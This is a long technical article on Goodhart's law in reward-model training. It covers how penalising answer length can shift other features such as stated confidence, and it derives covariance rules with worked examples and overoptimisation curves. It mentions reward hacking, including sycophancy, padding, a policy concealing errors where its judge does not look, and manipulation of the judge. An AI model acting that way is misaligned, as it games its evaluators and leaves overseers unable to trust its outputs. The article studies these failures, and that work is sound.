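# Goodhart's law across correlated surface features: what happens when a reward penalises one of them

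## Reward models, surface features and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with what it measures once people start to optimise it. Language model training is a common case. Developers cannot write down what makes an answer good, so they train the model to maximise a numerical reward that stands in for quality. Some of that reward comes from surface features, which are measurable properties of a text that can change while its quality stays the same, such as its length, the number of lists in it or a confident tone.

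Length is the familiar example. Longer answers tend to earn more reward, so answers grow longer under training, and developers often respond by subtracting a penalty for each token (a word or a piece of one). This penalty may also change other aspects of the model's behaviour. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chat model with length penalties of different strengths. Compared with no penalty, the strongest one shortened the mean answer from 204 tokens to 170, but it also raised the model's mean stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy where they started, so the penalty caused the change.

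This outcome is an instance of bias substitution, in which a correction reduces one exploited feature, another surface feature shifts, and quality does not improve. How often this happens, and whether anyone could have predicted that confidence would shift, depend on where the reward comes from and what an optimiser does with it.

### From preferences to a reward model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

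The preferences are comparisons. The language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. A mark of this kind carries no scale, since it tells which response won and nothing about the margin. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the scale. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability

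P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

The reward model that estimates these scores is typically a language model with one small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. In the notation of *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), it minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in score into a probability. The resulting score is the proxy reward. The calculation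 does not include the true reward, which is the quality the score is supposed to represent.

### Optimising against the score

In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model as it was before reward optimisation is the reference policy. Developers rarely maximise reward alone, because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses and its scores are dependable only near that range. They maximise

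average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the responses y that the policy writes to prompts x. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely writes. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly this distance is penalised.

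This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses of equal quality equally often, but one scores half a point more because it contains a list. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy writes the version with the list 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 148, so a small difference in reward leads the policy to include the list almost every time. The formula treats extra reward the same way whether it comes from quality or from the list.

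The scale of the rewards also matters because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can therefore produce different policies even if they rank every pair of responses identically.

Nobody can apply the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Several methods approach the optimum or achieve a similar effect.

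Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, gives each one the reward r − β(log π − log π₀), and raises the probability of responses that did better than expected. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward, and a clipping rule limits how much the policy gains from any one large change. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) omits the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

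If every response in a group earns the same score, the advantages are all zero and the group provides no learning signal, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes. A surface feature can therefore become more common only where it varies among responses to the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the balance between reward and KL distance depend on the spread of the group's scores, so the exact solution above describes a GRPO run only roughly.

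Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimum around, which expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The unknown Z(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both responses answer the same prompt. Developers can then minimise the resulting loss directly on the preference data, by making the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's probability higher for preferred responses than for rejected ones. This ratio acts as an implicit reward. Because it is learned from the same comparisons, it can also reward a feature that annotators favoured.

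Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a language model, scores them all with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It does not change the language model's weights. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The method takes less compute than a training run, so researchers can use it first to see what a reward model scores highly.

### How surface features enter the reward

Reward models pick up some surface features because annotators like them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a reward model as compressing many criteria into one number. In their account, the traits preserved include those that are easy to detect and regularly won approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. When an AI judge replaces the human annotator, the judge's own linguistic biases enter the reward.

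These preferences differ between datasets. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis by Findeis and colleagues of the principle that a neutral answer is better than an informative one. The principle matched 58.0% of the human labels on the relevant part of one preference dataset and 40.8% on the relevant part of another. A list of exploitable features for one reward model may therefore not apply to another.

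Not every such taste is contamination, since some readers do want a numbered list. Lambert argues that style is the most compelling way to understand RLHF. In his example, an early model answers a question about sleeping better with one plain sentence, while a modern one uses headings and a numbered list.

Other features affect the reward because they carry some information about quality. A longer answer has room to cover more of the question, but also room for hedging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so Lamparth and colleagues treat length as a feature that affects the reward in several ways, some of them legitimate. A correction that removes the entire effect of length also removes the legitimate part. When the true reward falls for a reason like this and no other surface feature has shifted, they call it overcorrection, which is a different failure from bias substitution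 and has a different remedy.

Preference data is often not enough to determine which of two correlated features makes a response better. Suppose that in every comparison the more informative response is also longer, by a proportional amount. One reward model gives a point for each unit of informativeness, another gives a point for the matching amount of length, and a third splits the point between them. All three assign the same probability to every label in the data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help distinguish them. They differ only on comparisons where length and informativeness don't rise together, such as those involving a long but empty response, which the data does not contain and an optimised policy may well write.

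In real preference data, length and informativeness do not always increase together, and only the pairs in which they diverge help separate their effects. Researchers try to measure the reward model's reliance on a feature, which is the weight the model gives it when the other measured features are held fixed. Reliance is a statistical quantity, so it does not establish that length itself changes the quality of an answer. Establishing this would require interventions, such as changing only a response's length, or assumptions that ordinary preference data do not justify.

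### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

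Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave them simple models and subdivided them.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. Suppose that quality and error vary equally among a model's responses and follow independent normal distributions. A response that scores two points above the average is then, in expectation, only one point better than the average. Best-of-n sampling therefore still picks a good response, but a worse one than its score suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the severity of the problem depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that heavy optimisation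 can become harmful rather than merely useless when extreme errors are common enough.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation carries the policy to a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 400 words, and the longer answer was usually better. A reward model that extrapolates this trend will give a high score to a 3,000-word answer that no one wants to read. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. The KL penalty is partly a defence against extremal Goodhart.

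Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informativeness makes answers both longer and better, so the reward model learns length as a feature, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only for interventions, not for selection among existing cases. Choosing the longest of a hundred ordinary answers will probably yield an informative one, but training a model to pad its answers will not make them more informative.

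Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that has its own goals and exploits someone else's reliance on the measure. In text generation, for example, a policy could predict what its judge checks and hide an error in the part the judge skips. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. That reassurance is now out of date, since the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists concealed errors and manipulation of the judge among the known patterns of reward hacking.

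Surface features such as length mostly involve the causal and extremal variants, often together. Manheim and Garrabrant model a single metric and remark in a footnote that several metrics follow similar dynamics. Their taxonomy is therefore too general to predict what happens after developers penalise one of many correlated features in a reward.

### Two predictions, and the possibility that the fix holds

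The more intuitive claim, the next-in-rank prediction, is that after developers penalise one feature, the policy shifts to the feature next most correlated with reward. The prediction covers only features that the policy can produce more of without the harder work of improving the answer.

The covariance prediction is instead that a penalty moves every other feature according to that feature's covariance with the penalised one in the policy's own responses. This is because the exact solution above only reweights responses that the reference policy could already write. A length penalty shifts weight from long responses to short ones, so features that tend to accompany length decline and those more common in short responses increase.

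The next-in-rank and covariance predictions can conflict. Suppose that lists have a correlation of 0.4 with reward and confident wording a correlation of 0.2, that lists are common in long answers and confident wording in short ones, and that developers penalise length. Lists should become more common according to the next-in-rank prediction. According to the covariance prediction, they should become rarer and the tone more confident, even though confident wording ranks lower. Only cases where the predictions conflict can decide between them, so a report that some other feature became more common after a penalty supports neither by itself.

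The fix may also work as intended, so that the penalised feature shrinks, the true reward rises and no off-target feature (one the correction was not aimed at) changes. The covariance prediction allows for this, since a feature that has no covariance with length should not change when length falls. This outcome is harder to reconcile with the next-in-rank prediction, because there is nearly always another feature next in rank that is easy to produce.

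Reward hacking matters in practice largely because it can recur after a fix. Patching a bug in the code that computes a reward removes that bug, but an optimiser run again on the patched reward will find whatever gap remains between the proxy and the true reward. Wang and colleagues go further and regard individual hacks as instances of one general strategy, which is to exploit whichever dimensions make the evaluator easier to satisfy than the task. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that when developers correct a reward in rounds, each round can move a bias elsewhere, and the moved bias then becomes the target of the next round.

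A penalty on length removes an incentive to write long answers but adds no direct incentive to write confident ones. Any change in confidence must therefore come through a link between the two features, either in the responses the policy writes or in how the reward model scores them. Describing exploitation as pressure that has to go somewhere can mislead, because the objective contains no fixed amount of exploitation.

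## Calculating where the pressure goes when one feature is penalised

If a length penalty can change confidence only through a link between the two, the size of the change should depend on how strong that link is. Lamparth and colleagues give a small model with an exact formula for this dependence. They built it to show that every outcome in their classification of corrections can occur, and they say it isn't meant as an empirical model of RLHF. This section uses it to make the two predictions precise enough to show that they differ.

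### The linear-Gaussian model

The model has a single prompt and treats a response as a list of feature values, such as length, amount of formatting and expressed confidence. Each value is a deviation from the reference policy's average. Under the reference policy, the features follow a joint normal distribution N(0, Σ). The matrix Σ has each feature's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. A covariance is positive when two features tend to rise together. The proxy reward is a sum of the features weighted by the vector c.

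For one feature f with variance 1 and weight c, the reference density is proportional to exp(−f²/2). The optimal policy multiplies it by exp(cf/β), which gives, up to a constant, exp(−(f − c/β)²/2), the same bell curve moved along by c/β. With several features the algebra is the same (completing the square) and the result is

optimised policy = N(Σc/β, Σ)

Optimisation therefore shifts the features' means without changing their variances or correlations. Each mean depends on the feature's own weight and on the weights of the features correlated with it, so the mean can shift even for a feature with zero weight in the reward.

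Now let developers remove the weight a from feature 1 and leave the other weights alone. Every mean changes by −a/β times that feature's covariance with feature 1. If features 1 and 2 both have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, then

change in the mean of feature 2 = −ρa/β

Feature 2's own weight cancels out of the change in its mean because it adds the same amount before and after the correction. The reward model's weight on confidence therefore doesn't affect how far confidence moves when the weight on length is removed. This is a problem for the next-in-rank prediction, which orders the candidates by their relation to reward.

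Because of the minus sign, only features negatively correlated with length increase. Lamparth and colleagues describe pressure being redirected onto correlated features, but their definition counts a shift in either direction. In the harmful case they use for their impossibility theorem, the correlation is positive and the off-target feature becomes rarer.

### The local covariance rule

For small changes in a penalty, a version of the result holds without assuming that features are normally distributed or that the reward model is a weighted sum. Neither assumption is true of real features and reward models.

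Let the penalised reward be r − λfᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature that developers want to reduce and λ is the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy for a prompt x is then

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp[(r(x,y) − λfᵢ(x,y))/β] / Z(x)

Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to λ. The reference policy and the reward drop out, and what remains is −(fᵢ − mean of fᵢ)/β. The mean comes from differentiating Z(x), and it is the policy's own average for that prompt. As the penalty rises, a response that is longer than this average loses probability and a shorter one gains it. Multiplying by any other feature fⱼ and averaging over responses gives the local covariance rule:

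rate of change of the mean of fⱼ = −Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ)/β

The derivation holds for any fⱼ. If fⱼ is the penalised feature itself, the covariance is a variance, so at the optimum a length penalty never makes answers longer. If fⱼ is the true reward, a slightly stronger length penalty improves answers exactly when the longer ones among the policy's current answers to the same prompt tend to be worse.

The covariance has to be calculated among responses to the same prompt, because a penalty cannot move probability from one prompt to another. A covariance calculated over responses to many prompts is the sum of the average covariance within prompts and the covariance between the prompts' averages, and only the within-prompt part affects what the penalty does. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a prompt's difficulty plausibly drives the average length of its answers. Suppose coding questions draw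 long, heavily formatted answers while small talk draws short, plain ones. Length and formatting will then be strongly correlated across all the responses, even if they are unrelated among answers to any one question.

The rule also has an exact form for penalties of any size. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the optimum shifts the mean of any behaviour by that behaviour's covariance with exp(reward/β) under the starting policy, divided by the average of exp(reward/β). The same identity covers a correction if the unpenalised optimum serves as the starting policy and −λfᵢ as the reward:

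change in the mean of fⱼ = Cov(fⱼ, exp(−λfᵢ/β)) / average of exp(−λfᵢ/β)

For a small λ, this reduces to the local rule. None of this mathematics is specific to language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential optimum to the Gibbs distribution in statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that work on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

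These formulas use only responses and their scores, so anyone with a reward model and a large sample of responses can estimate the effect of a penalty before training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the underlying technique for a different purpose. It takes 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and weights each one exponentially by its reward to calculate the true reward and KL distance that an ideally trained policy would have.

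### A worked example with four features

The numbers in this example are invented. All variances and β are 1. The reward gives length a weight of 1, formatting 0.6, confidence 0.3 and quality 0.5. Length has a correlation of +0.4 with formatting and −0.3 with confidence, and the other correlations are zero. The correction removes all the weight on length.

| | Reward weight | Correlation with length | Mean before | Mean after, same β | Mean after, same KL distance |
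|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 (then 0) | | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Formatting | 0.6 | +0.4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| Confidence | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Quality | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| KL distance | | | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Before the correction, the mean of length is 1 + (0.4 × 0.6) − (0.3 × 0.3) = 1.15, where the three terms come from the weights on length, formatting and confidence. Confidence starts at zero even though the reward favours it, because its own weight raises it by 0.3 and the weight on length lowers it by 0.3. Inspecting the unpenalised policy would therefore reveal nothing wrong with its confidence.

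Removing the weight on length while keeping β at 1 raises confidence from zero to 0.30 and lowers formatting from 1.00 to 0.60. Confidence would have risen by the same amount, from −0.30 to zero, if the reward had given it no weight. Formatting ranked next after length by correlation with the original reward (0.71 against 0.81), while the correlation for confidence was exactly zero. The only surface feature that grows is therefore the one that ranked last. Quality does not change, so this is a case of bias substitution if quality is the true reward. A little extra length remains because the weight on formatting still favours long answers.

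### Fixed β and fixed KL distance

The correction also keeps the policy much closer to the reference policy. In the linear-Gaussian model, the optimal policy's KL distance from the reference is the variance of the reward under the reference policy divided by 2β². Removing length from the reward cuts that variance from 2.0 to 0.7, which reduces the KL distance from 1.0 to 0.35. At a fixed β, the objective has no term that would restore the lost distance.

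After the correction, developers may train until the policy has moved a certain distance, or lower β because the corrected run seems to be learning too little. In the example, lowering β to about 0.59 restores the KL distance to 1.0 and multiplies every mean by 1.69, as shown in the last column of the table. Formatting returns to 1.01, confidence reaches 0.51 and quality reaches 0.85, so the same correction now improves the true reward and no longer counts as bias substitution.

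Each change from the first column of means to the last has two parts. One is the covariance shift, which is −0.40 for formatting and +0.30 for confidence. The other is a general expansion equal to 0.69 times the feature's mean at the old β. This expansion adds 0.41 to formatting and 0.21 to confidence. It favours whatever the corrected reward favours, and it is the part that resembles pressure moving to the next feature in line. If the features were uncorrelated, it would be the only part. With the same weights, formatting would then rise by 0.34, quality by 0.28 and confidence by 0.17, and the next-in-rank prediction would be right about the surface feature.

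The covariance prediction assumes that β and the reward's scale stay fixed, whereas the next-in-rank prediction assumes a fixed optimisation budget, or rewards rescaled to the same effect. The next-in-rank prediction also requires the other features to be only weakly correlated with the penalised one. In the example these correlations are not weak, and confidence rises far more than formatting whether β or the optimisation budget is fixed.

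The next-in-rank prediction is better at identifying which surface feature is most exaggerated after the correction. That feature is formatting in both columns, because the distance of each feature's mean from the reference policy depends on the feature's correlation with the corrected reward. Someone who looks only at the corrected policy may conclude that the penalty made formatting the most exaggerated feature.

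Rescaling the reward can unintentionally restore the budget. Lamparth and colleagues describe a normalised correction, which removes a feature's contribution and then multiplies the remaining reward by a constant to restore its original root-mean-square size on the audit set (the fixed responses used for testing). If the audit set in the example consists of reference responses, that constant is √2.0/√0.7, or 1.69, and the normalised correction at the old β produces exactly the last column. Lamparth and colleagues warn that the plain and normalised corrections can move an off-target feature in opposite directions. This happens to formatting in the example, though its rise is tiny.

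Reward whitening, a common step in PPO, works similarly. It subtracts the batch's average reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The subtraction leaves the optimum essentially unchanged, but the division makes the effective KL coefficient β times the standard deviation of the reward. In the linear-Gaussian model, the optimum for a whitened reward is at a KL distance of 1/(2β²) whatever the reward is, so whitening fixes the KL budget. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation tends to have the same effect. A run with either step and an unchanged nominal β should therefore look more like the last column than the one before it. The correspondence is loose because the standard deviation comes from the current policy's responses and drifts during training.

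Correcting a reward can also increase its variance. Lamparth and colleagues give a case with weights of 0.5, 1 and 1, in which the first feature correlates at −0.6 and −0.4 with the other two. Removing the first feature raises the reward's variance from 1.25 to 2.0, because that feature had been offsetting the others. At the same β, the corrected reward moves the policy further from the reference than the original.

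### What makes a feature cheap

The next-in-rank prediction concerns features that are easy to move, meaning that the policy can shift their mean a long way per unit of KL distance. The smallest KL distance that moves a feature's mean by an amount d is d²/(2 × variance), with the variance taken under the reference policy, so features with higher variance are easier to move. A KL distance of 1 can move any feature's mean by at most 1.41 standard deviations. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 60 tokens in length and 0.5 in number of headings, that distance is enough for 85 extra tokens or 0.7 of an extra heading.

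If a feature is either present or absent, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that have it. A closing offer of further help has a variance of 0.25 if it appears in half of all responses and 0.0099 if it appears in 1% of them. In the second case, the same reward will at first raise its frequency about 25 times more slowly.

How easily reward can raise a feature, whether quality or a surface feature, depends on how much that feature varies across the reference policy's answers. If some answers to a question are good and others poor, reward can raise quality quickly. But if the reference policy finds a correct proof only once in a thousand attempts, a reward that values both the proof and a confident tone will change the tone first. In the four-feature example every variance is 1, so all the features are equally easy to change, and only their weights and correlations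 make them respond differently.

### Where the model fails

When the reward is not a weighted sum, optimisation changes the covariances as well as the means. Lamparth and colleagues analysed a reward that also includes the square of length, with a positive coefficient γ. The off-target shift keeps its sign but grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2γ/β). With γ at 0.4 and β at 4, it is 25% larger than the shift calculated from the reference policy's covariance. They fitted rewards to 100,000 simulated preferences, with 50 repetitions, and measured shifts between −0.1558 and −0.1566. The predicted shift was −0.1563.

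A reward for two features in combination can change the direction, as well as the size, of the effect that penalising one has on the other. Suppose the reward in the four-feature example also included 0.5 × length × confidence, a bonus for answers that are both long and assured. The optimised policy would then produce more such answers, and the covariance between length and confidence would go from −0.30 under the reference policy to +0.14. A small length penalty would now lower confidence. The local rule still holds, because it uses the current policy's covariance, but a forecast based on reference responses would wrongly show confidence rising.

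Large penalties cause a related problem. Suppose a policy writes short, medium and long answers equally often. Their lengths are 1, 2 and 3, and their average confidence is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. The covariance between length and confidence is slightly positive, so the local rule predicts that confidence will fall. With λ/β at 0.3, mean confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.69. With λ/β at 3, it rises to 0.78 because nearly all the answers are now short. The exact formula covers both cases, but it needs a good sample of the responses that the penalised policy will favour.

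Such a sample may not exist. If a type of response has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the reference policy, 8,192 draws will contain no example of it about 92% of the time. If it also scores 3 points more than everything else and β is 0.2, it makes up 97% of the optimal policy's output. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats this as a matter of coverage, meaning that the reference policy must place enough probability on high-reward responses. Lamparth and colleagues also call reweighting unreliable once the optimised policy concentrates on responses the reference policy rarely produces.

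In the linear-Gaussian model, the average squared weight of a reference response is exp(2 × KL distance), so the effective sample size falls quickly as the KL distance grows. By the usual measure, 8,192 reference draws are equivalent to about 1,100 draws from the optimised policy at a KL distance of 1, and to less than one at a distance of 5.

All of these calculations also assume that training reaches the optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates a proof that any policy's value on the training objective falls short of the best possible value by β times its KL distance from the optimal policy. This guarantees little about off-target features. In the four-feature example, after the correction at fixed β, the optimum improves the objective by 0.35 over the reference policy. A policy could miss the entire rise in confidence and lose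 only 0.045 of that improvement, so the objective can be close to its maximum when an off-target feature has barely begun to move.

Actual training runs can stop far short of the optimum. In the run where a length penalty was followed by overconfidence, the strongest penalty subtracted 0.08 points of reward per token, and β was 0.02. At the exact optimum, each additional token would make an answer about 55 times less likely, other things being equal, so answers would be extremely short. They actually became only about a sixth shorter. GRPO's rescaling of rewards accounts for some of the gap, but 600 training steps evidently did not come near the optimum for that β. For such a run, the magnitudes the formula gives are of little use, and at most its signs might be right.

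Another version of the rule covers incomplete training by following the policy step by step. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive it in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and identify it as the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let ω be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the mean of any measurable property of responses equals the covariance of ω with that property under the old policy. This holds even if training hasn't reached an optimum, as long as every response the new policy can produce was already possible under the old one.

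One of their experiments trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half of the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test questions. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the models followed almost none. The sample question has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, and following it would have no covariance with reward. The estimate from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, but the equation is true by construction, so this agreement mainly shows that the sampling was adequate. The contrast between the hint conditions is better evidence that covariance with reward determines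 what spreads.

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a model during 20 steps of GRPO on school mathematics problems. Features whose activity was positively correlated with reward at the start generally became stronger, and negatively correlated ones generally became weaker. Most of the change had happened by steps 3 to 5, while accuracy on the training batches kept improving. The initial correlation predicted the direction of most changes, but not their size or timing.

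Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as accounting, not a way to forecast a run, because ω is known only after the update. The value of ω also reflects whatever the update did to the network. All of a language model's responses share the same parameters, so an update can make a response more likely even when that would not be expected from its reward or features. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the causes with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

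Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward as a possible remedy for an unwanted trait. The covariance rule also applies to the penalty, so the penalty would also move every other trait that varies with the unwanted one among the policy's answers to the same prompt.

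## Overoptimisation curves and ensembles of reward models

Using the covariance rule to find a penalty's effect on the true reward requires measuring that reward, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of every training run. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

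### The gold reward curves

The stand-in, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as better. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these comparisons, and a policy with 1.2 billion parameters then optimised against one proxy at a time. The gold model can score any response, so the experimenters could track the proxy and gold rewards throughout optimisation.

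One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the gold score was back up to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

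Let d be the square root of the KL distance. The average gain in gold reward over the reference policy is then close to

d × (g − h × d) for best-of-n sampling

d × (g − h × log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient g sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and h sets how fast the losses build up. Each method has its own values of g and h. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results with up to 60,000.

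The paper only plots its coefficients, so this example uses invented values of g = 1 and h = 0.2 or 0.1. The KL distance of best-of-n sampling comes from the standard formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Samples (n) | KL distance | d | Gold reward, h = 0.2 | Gold reward, h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
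| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

With h at 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = g/2h = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Sixteen samples achieve 79% of the peak, while 60,000 use 43 times as much compute as 1,400 and give slightly worse answers. Halving h doubles the peak's height and moves it to d = 5. That peak is out of reach in practice because it requires a KL distance of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

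Larger proxies had a smaller h. In reinforcement learning, a single value of g fitted every proxy size, so proxy size affected only the losses. Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold reward, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance, and the coefficients showed no clear trend with the amount of data. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance.

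In these runs, the KL penalty protected against overoptimisation no better than stopping training early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Gao and colleagues also calculated, but did not test, what would happen if developers divided a run into k rounds and trained a new reward model for each. If g and h stay the same and the distances d add up, the final gold reward rises by h × d × log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, which fits the diminishing gains that Wang and colleagues describe.

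An important limitation of this design is that it counts the gold model's biases as quality. If the gold model and the proxy both overvalue long answers, padding raises the measured true reward. The curves therefore show only the errors that the proxy does not share with the gold model that labelled its data.

### Revisions to the curves

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose a form for the missing trend with data. They prove, for a simplified model of responses with normally distributed quality, that M comparisons and a KL distance of K can support a gain of at most roughly √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds log M, the data cannot support further improvement. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation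 in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so these results hardly separate the two. √log M fitted better for the larger proxies. Either way, the returns from more data are poor, because a 500-fold increase in comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, contrary to a common assumption, the optimised reward does not always grow like the square root of the KL distance. They prove that at the optimum the gain in reward equals β times the sum of two KL distances, one from the optimised policy to the reference policy and the other in the reverse direction. If rewards are normally distributed, as in the linear-Gaussian model, the two distances are equal and the gain is exactly the reward's standard deviation times √(2 × KL distance).

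Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared real methods with this limit on summarisation and safety tasks. Best-of-n sampling came close to the limit at every KL distance, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it even after a wide search for good settings. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same reward. A reinforcement learning run can thus move a policy far from its starting point without bringing it close to the optimum that the covariance rule describes.

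### Regressional and extremal error with several features

None of these curves identifies the features that a policy exploits, but their shape does narrow down the kind of error involved.

In the regressional account, the proxy's error is a sum of features. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1 among a model's responses, and that length, formatting and confidence add independent, normally distributed errors with variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In expectation, each part contributes to a high score in proportion to its variance, so a response that scores 2 points above average gets 1 point from quality, 0.5 from length, 0.3 from formatting and 0.2 from confidence.

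If developers remove length from the reward and select equally hard, the contributions become 1.15 for quality, 0.35 for formatting and 0.23 for confidence, each 15% higher than before. The same general expansion occurs in the four-feature example, where the next surface feature in rank rises the most in absolute terms.

Under this account, more optimisation can never lower the true reward, because expected quality is a fixed fraction of the proxy score. If quality and error are correlated and both are normal, expected quality is still a linear function of the proxy score, so it cannot rise and then fall. The gold curves do rise and then fall, and Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must be present. They attribute most of h to extremal error.

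In the extremal account, the reward model is roughly right about each feature up to some point and wrong beyond it. Suppose a reward gives equal weight to length and lists, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. Length has no real value. Lists are worth x − x²/4 to readers, where x is the average number of lists above the reference level, so their value peaks at x = 2. At a KL distance of 4, the optimal policy raises both features by 2, which gives lists their maximum value of 1.00. If developers then remove length from the reward and train to the same KL distance, the policy raises only lists, by 2.83, and their value falls to 0.83.

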